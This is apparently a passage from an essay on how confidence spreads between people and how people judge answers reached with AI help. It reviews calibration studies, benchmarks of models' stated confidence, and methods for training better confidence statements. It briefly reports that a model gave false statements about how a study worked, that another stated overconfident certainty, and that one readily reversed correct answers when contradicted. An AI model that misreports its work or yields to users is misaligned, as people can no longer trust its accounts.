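
Listeners also judge experts by how sure they sound. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two financial advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise. People preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, and thought she knew more, even though her extra confidence wasn't justified.

In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1993 study by Paese and Kinnaly. Participants took a knowledge test, then saw another person's answers and how certain that person was of each. The other person was fictitious, so the researchers could vary accuracy and confidence separately. Participants who saw confident but mostly wrong answers rated the other person as more knowledgeable, copied some of the answers and became more overconfident themselves.

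Confidence can be a reasonable clue to ability, because people who rate themselves higher perform somewhat better on average. The signalling theory described earlier offers one explanation for why listeners believe them. But some people are habitually more confident than others. If a doctor says "90%" about every diagnosis, a patient learns little about her own case from that number. Confidence is a better guide when the listener knows how often that expert has been right when equally confident in the past.

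Experiments have had conflicting results on how listeners react when they learn that someone's confidence was misplaced. In a study by Tenney and colleagues (2007), people read testimony from witnesses in an imaginary trial. At first, they found a confident witness more believable. But once they learned that the witnesses had made an error, they found a witness who had been sure of the mistaken claim less believable than one who had expressed doubt about it.

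Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found a milder reaction to overconfidence. In three studies, group members still thought well of people who they learned had overrated their own ability. The results may differ because the jurors had to decide whether to believe particular statements, while the group members were judging a person, whose confidence may have seemed attractive in itself.

### How overconfidence spreads

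Confident people can also change how others judge their own abilities. In their first study, Cheng and colleagues asked 104 students to guess strangers' personalities from photographs and estimate how their accuracy ranked against other students'. The students then worked in random pairs for 15 minutes and estimated the rank of their original guesses again. The correlation between partners' overplacement was −0.12 before they worked together, which could easily be chance, and 0.32 afterwards.

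The second study involved no conversation. Of the 425 participants, 266 saw two answers supposedly from an earlier participant who had guessed people's weights from photographs. They also saw the rank this "partner" claimed and the partner's real rank. The other 159 saw the same photographs as examples, with no partner. Everyone then guessed the weights of two other people and estimated their own rank for each guess.

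| Partner | Partner's real percentile | Partner's claimed percentile | Participants' average error about their own rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 24 and 26 | 91 and 89 | 15 points too high |
| Realistic | 24 and 26 | 26 and 28 | 11 points too low |
| No partner | – | – | 2 points too low |

People who saw the overconfident partner still overrated themselves, even though they could tell that the partner was wrong and could win a prize for accuracy. The realistic partner also made people less accurate, by making them too modest. So people copied the partner's level of confidence, whether or not it was justified.

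A fourth study, with 248 people, confirmed this. Participants overplaced themselves by about 20 points after seeing a partner who claimed to be around the 90th percentile, and by about 6 after seeing one who claimed to be around the 27th. The partner's actual skill at the task made no clear difference. Those who saw an overconfident partner recognized that the partner wasn't very competent, and thought they had been little influenced.

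The effect also passed from one person to the next. In the third study, 255 new people each saw the answers of a real participant from the second study. They overplaced themselves by about 9 points if that participant had seen an overconfident partner, and by almost nothing if the participant had seen a realistic one. In the last two studies, the effect lasted for several days and carried over to a different task, but people copied overconfidence only from members of their own group.

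Cheng and colleagues didn't try to establish why this happens. Participants may have used the partner's numbers as a hint about what a normal answer looked like, without becoming more confident in their own ability. They also had little other information to judge by. In the first study, students' estimates of their rank were unrelated to their real rank. People who know more about their own performance might be harder to influence.

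If confidence spreads like this at work, an outsider shouldn't treat several colleagues' confidence as independent evidence. Like the guru's followers, they may have caught it from one person. An outsider will learn more by asking each colleague for an opinion before they discuss the question.

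## Reasoning with the help of AI

Someone who asks an AI for an answer is in much the same position as a novice consulting an expert. She also has to judge the answer without the signs of weakness she might have noticed by working it out herself. If Maria solves a logic problem alone, she may notice that she hesitated between two options or never quite understood a premise. If she asks a chatbot, she gets an answer and a fluent explanation in seconds, but that ease is a poor guide to whether she understood the question.

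### Twenty logic questions with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people judge answers they reach with the help of AI. In the first of two studies, 246 people in the United States answered the 20 logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had used. Each question appeared next to a ChatGPT window, and participants had to send at least one message about it before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer, then guessed how many they had got right.

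Participants who used AI got 13.0 answers right on average but guessed that they had got 16.5. Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no AI, averaged 9.5. The AI study reports a gain of three points and an overestimate of four, but both differences are about 3.5. None of the participants who used AI scored above 16, so their average guess was higher than the best score.

ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts, so people would have done slightly better by copying all its answers. Afterwards, they guessed that it would have got 17.7 right by itself, about four too many. They thought they would have got 11.6 without it, only about two more than Jansen's participants managed. Much of the error in their guesses about their own scores may therefore have come from overrating ChatGPT rather than themselves, because someone who copies all its answers will expect to get the score they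 think it would get.

### Did using AI make people worse judges?

The ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by more than twice as much as Jansen and colleagues' participants, who overestimated theirs by 1.4 points. ChatGPT may not have caused the difference, because the two groups came from different websites, years apart, and only the ChatGPT users rated their confidence in every answer.

The second study included its own comparison group, with 245 participants using ChatGPT and 207 working alone. Fernandes and colleagues promised both groups extra money for accurate guesses. The last column of the table gives the AUC, the measure of discrimination on which 0.5 equals chance.

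| | Score | Guess | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Jansen and colleagues, no AI | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.4 | – |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

In this fairer comparison, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by the same amount, so they overestimated as much with it as without it. They were also equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The study shows that AI users badly overrate their results, but it does not show that AI made them worse at judging their own performance.

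AI can improve calibration. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI help with novices who didn't. Both groups were very overconfident, but when they said they were 100% sure, novices with AI scored about 45% on average, while those without it scored about 35%.

### Did the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappear?

Fernandes and colleagues reported that the Dunning–Kruger effect "ceased to exist" with AI, but in their first study, low scorers still overestimated themselves more than high scorers did.

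| Group | People | Score | Guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

In the second study, the pattern was weaker with ChatGPT. The difference between the lowest and highest groups was 0.73 standard deviations, about half the 1.42 found without it.

The stronger claim comes from a statistical model, related to the one Jansen and colleagues used, that is meant to separate skill from luck. In this model, σ (sigma) is 1 when people's guesses fully follow their skill and higher when the guesses stay too close together. It was 1.78 for Jansen's participants and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users. In the second study, it was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it.

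The model probably overstates how much luck contributes to differences in scores. It assumes that every question has the same chance of being answered correctly, independently of the others. If everyone had a 65% chance on each of the 20 questions, about 11 of the 246 people should have scored 17 or more by luck, but none did. A likely reason is that ChatGPT kept getting the same questions wrong for everyone. The model would therefore attribute some real overestimation by low scorers to luck.

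AI also made people's scores so similar that the Dunning–Kruger pattern was less likely to appear. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how they had done.

### Knowing about AI and pasting in questions

People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (the correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). They guessed higher scores than other people did but scored no higher. The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and knowledge was self-reported, so someone who generally rates herself highly would tend to overrate both her knowledge of AI and her score.

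Many participants may have judged their answers poorly because they hardly examined them. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Participants sent an average of about 2.4 messages per question (11,944 in total) rather than just one, but roughly three-quarters of the messages were near-copies of the question. People often asked again but less often asked something new, such as why another option was wrong. Participants had no instructions to ask such questions, so the study can't show whether doing so would have helped.

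The results also depend on the model's age. The studies used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which got 68% of the questions right. If it had got 19 out of 20, people who copied its answers and guessed that they had scored 17 would have underestimated their scores by two points, without being any better at judging their own performance.

### Good work without understanding

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) offers a broader interpretation of such results, called "metacognitive decoupling". When people work without AI, the quality of their work is a good indication of how well they understand the subject, so they can reasonably judge themselves by it. But a student using AI can hand in an excellent essay on a subject she barely understands. Koch argues that researchers should therefore separately measure the work, the understanding behind it, people's opinion of their own ability,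 and their calibration.

The paper has no new data, but it describes several studies that fit parts of this account. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, those who practised maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better during practice. When they later took a test without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it, so their understanding had fallen behind despite their better practice work.

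Koch also describes an experiment by Mark Steyvers's group in which 301 people saw AI answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. People may mistake following an explanation for understanding the subject, much as Rozenblit and Keil's students overrated their understanding of zips and helicopters.

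Koch also says that the gap between people's performance and their self-assessment widens with AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. It relies on the comparison with Jansen's participants. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, the gap was the same in both groups.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

People can also be wrong about whether AI helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers doing 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit the use of AI.

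Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

A developer can see how long a task took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. She has to estimate that, and may base her estimate on what she expected or on how easy the work felt. The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% time saving.

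The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both results could have been due to chance.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they wanted to use it for. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before.

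Developers' own impressions are still a poor measure of how much faster AI makes them. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Of the groups surveyed, METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

People also overestimate how much time AI saves them in much simpler work. In three studies with 2,691 people, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5.

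### Following an AI that is wrong

To measure how often people accept bad advice from an AI, researchers have to control when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave did this in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 people and problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly, at random.

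In the first of three experiments, according to PsyPost, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the problems right. People who could use it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% right when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

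Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that people who scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, used the chatbot less and rejected its wrong answers more often.

A human adviser who doesn't know enough to answer may hesitate or suggest asking someone else. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw points out that AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt". If AI answers came with accurate confidence ratings, users would know which answers to check.

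### How accurate is an AI's stated confidence?

Researchers can ask a language model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, then score it as they would a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation or picturing moving objects. Others had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

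The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and saying "25%" every time would give 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Brier scores can be similar despite a large difference in insight. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 with a constant confidence of 70.5%. Compared with these baselines, the volunteer's actual confidence ratings improved the score by 0.103, and Gemini's by only 0.040. But the volunteer was only one person, and could easily see that nobody would know the colour of the kiosk.

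Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions, three times each, about a made-up collection of financial documents. The table compares two of the models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when they had only the documents they needed.

| | Answers at 90–100% confidence | Share right | Answers below 90% | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
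| Fable 5 | 97 | 95% | 26 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 123 | 83% | 0 | – |

Fable 5's average confidence in the first column was 94.5%, almost exactly its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 98.5%, about 16 points above its accuracy.

Someone who checked only answers with less than 90% confidence would check 26 of Fable 5's answers, including eight of its 13 mistakes. She would check none of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, because they all had at least 90% confidence.

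Sánchez then hid the relevant documents among many others. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. This doesn't by itself show that the models were badly calibrated, because a model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it is 95% confident in all its wrong answers.

The grading program was also too strict and rejected some correct answers because they had a date or company name in a different form. After a provisional regrading, the 72% fell to about 50%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's real overconfidence may be smaller than it looks.

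Older models show a pattern like the one in people. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages and reported that models were more overconfident when they were weaker or the language was rarer. As with people, this can happen because confidence stays high while accuracy falls, so it doesn't show that weak models have a special deficit in self-assessment.

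*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, newer models gave confidence ratings that were more consistent with their own verdicts. But a confidence rating can be consistent with a verdict that is wrong.

*Certainty robustness* (2026) found that telling an AI it is mistaken is an unreliable way to test its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but it was extremely prone to changing its answer when a user contradicted it. Such a reversal therefore isn't good evidence that the first answer was wrong.

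### Training models to state better confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tried to improve two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, and measure how often it gives its most common answer.
2. Work out how often answers with that level of agreement are right, and turn the agreement into a percentage.
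3. Train the model to state that percentage along with its answer.

The models were trained on academic questions, school maths and trivia, then tested on these subjects and on new ones. In the table of results for GPT-4.1-mini, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | AUC, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
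| School maths (trained) | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |

Calibration feedback usually reduces people's overconfidence without improving their discrimination, the ability to tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Here the models improved in discrimination too, although they answered no more questions correctly than before.

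The benefit carried over only partly to new subjects. The improvement in discrimination on legal questions could have been due to chance, and calibration got worse on questions about common misconceptions. One possible reason is that a model can repeat a misconception every time, so the method would teach it to be confident in a wrong answer. No other answer comes up, as with people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

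The training also didn't carry over to a different way of expressing confidence. Models that had learned to give percentages were no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training them on both tasks together gave broader improvements.

### What happens when people see the confidence

Even accurate confidence ratings are useful only if people respond to them sensibly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five options. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer.

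The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to half of the 20 puzzles, with a label showing its confidence in each answer. For eight puzzles, the label was helpful, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. For seven, it was misleading, showing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five answers were labelled medium confidence.

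After people saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when its confidence labels were helpful, but by only 2 when the labels were misleading. People tended to accept wrong answers labelled high-confidence and reject right answers labelled low-confidence. They also found the AI more useful when its confidence was high.

These results probably exaggerate what a well-calibrated AI could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but labels that are always helpful separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Even a perfectly calibrated AI should be wrong one time in five when it is 80% confident, and each of those mistakes would count as misleading in this experiment.

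The helpful and misleading labels also came with different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order. Some of the difference between 20 and 2 points could therefore come from the puzzles or from practice.

An AI's confidence can also affect how people judge themselves. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence the AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when people saw an overconfident human partner.

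### When the AI is seldom wrong

Accepting an AI's answer without checking it can be sensible. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In their first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. The gains and losses cancel out when the chatbot is right 37.5% of the time, because 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Above that rate, people do better with it on average, even if they accept most of its mistakes.

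As AI improves, checking its answers can start to do harm. Suppose Tom checks every answer an AI gives him. He corrects half of the wrong answers but wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

| AI's right answers | Mistakes Tom corrects | Right answers Tom spoils | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 3.5 | 81.5 |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 |
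| 98 | 1 | 4.9 | 94.1 |

Checking the weakest AI's answers gives Tom 11.5 more right answers, but checking the strongest AI's leaves him with about four fewer than if he copied everything. In practice, he would probably also catch fewer than half of a strong AI's mistakes, because the obvious ones tend to disappear first as AI improves.

People who overrate their own reasoning are likely to reject good advice. Koch describes a 249-person study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which participants who overestimated their own competence relied too little on an AI.

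Trials with doctors show that access to a capable AI doesn't guarantee better decisions. Barone and colleagues describe one in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. In another trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, but the physicians using it took about two minutes longer per case. They may have spent that time thinking more carefully or checking the AI's suggestions. Neither result shows whether overconfidence limited the benefit.

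Checking is still worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the check itself is reliable. For example, running a computer program to test it is less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than rereading the code and having second thoughts.

An AI can also be nearly perfect on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. In Sánchez's test with the relevant documents hidden among others, the six models answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly when an answer took two linked steps, but only 38% to 71% when it took five. Someone who learned to trust an AI on the easy questions would be overconfident in its answers to the hard ones.

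### Remedies that researchers have tested

Paying people to be careful has had modest effects at best. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, which offered no reward for accuracy, participants overestimated their scores by 3.5 points. In another study, where participants could earn an extra £0.50 for accuracy, they overestimated by 3.8 points.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately used an AI that was usually wrong. With the AI, people got 9% of the questions right and admitted that they didn't know in 3% of cases, compared with 27% and 44% without it. When the researchers paid the AI users, these figures rose only to 16% and 8%, still well below the results without AI.

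Changing what the AI does has worked better, at least for learning. Bastani and colleagues tested a second chatbot that made students explain their reasoning before it revealed an answer. During practice, students using it did 127% better than students without AI, while those using the ordinary chatbot did 48% better. The second chatbot also greatly reduced the harm to students' results when they later worked alone. According to Koch's summary, the experiment measured how well students performed, so it doesn't show whether they became better judges of what they knew.

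In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) built a chatbot with several modes for making students think, and compared these with a standard chatbot. Students who used the standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot but learned the least. Guided hints produced the most learning, but a mode called "future-self explanations" brought students' sense of understanding closest to what they had actually learned. Students found this mode more demanding.

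Sánchez proposes giving users a "receipt" for each claim, a link to the exact evidence behind it. During work on the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables alongside false statements about how the study worked. Sánchez noticed that its account was inconsistent and checked the source files. A receipt should make such checks quicker, and a person who looks up the evidence doesn't have to rely on how confident the AI sounds. But Sánchez did not test whether receipts help people catch more mistakes.
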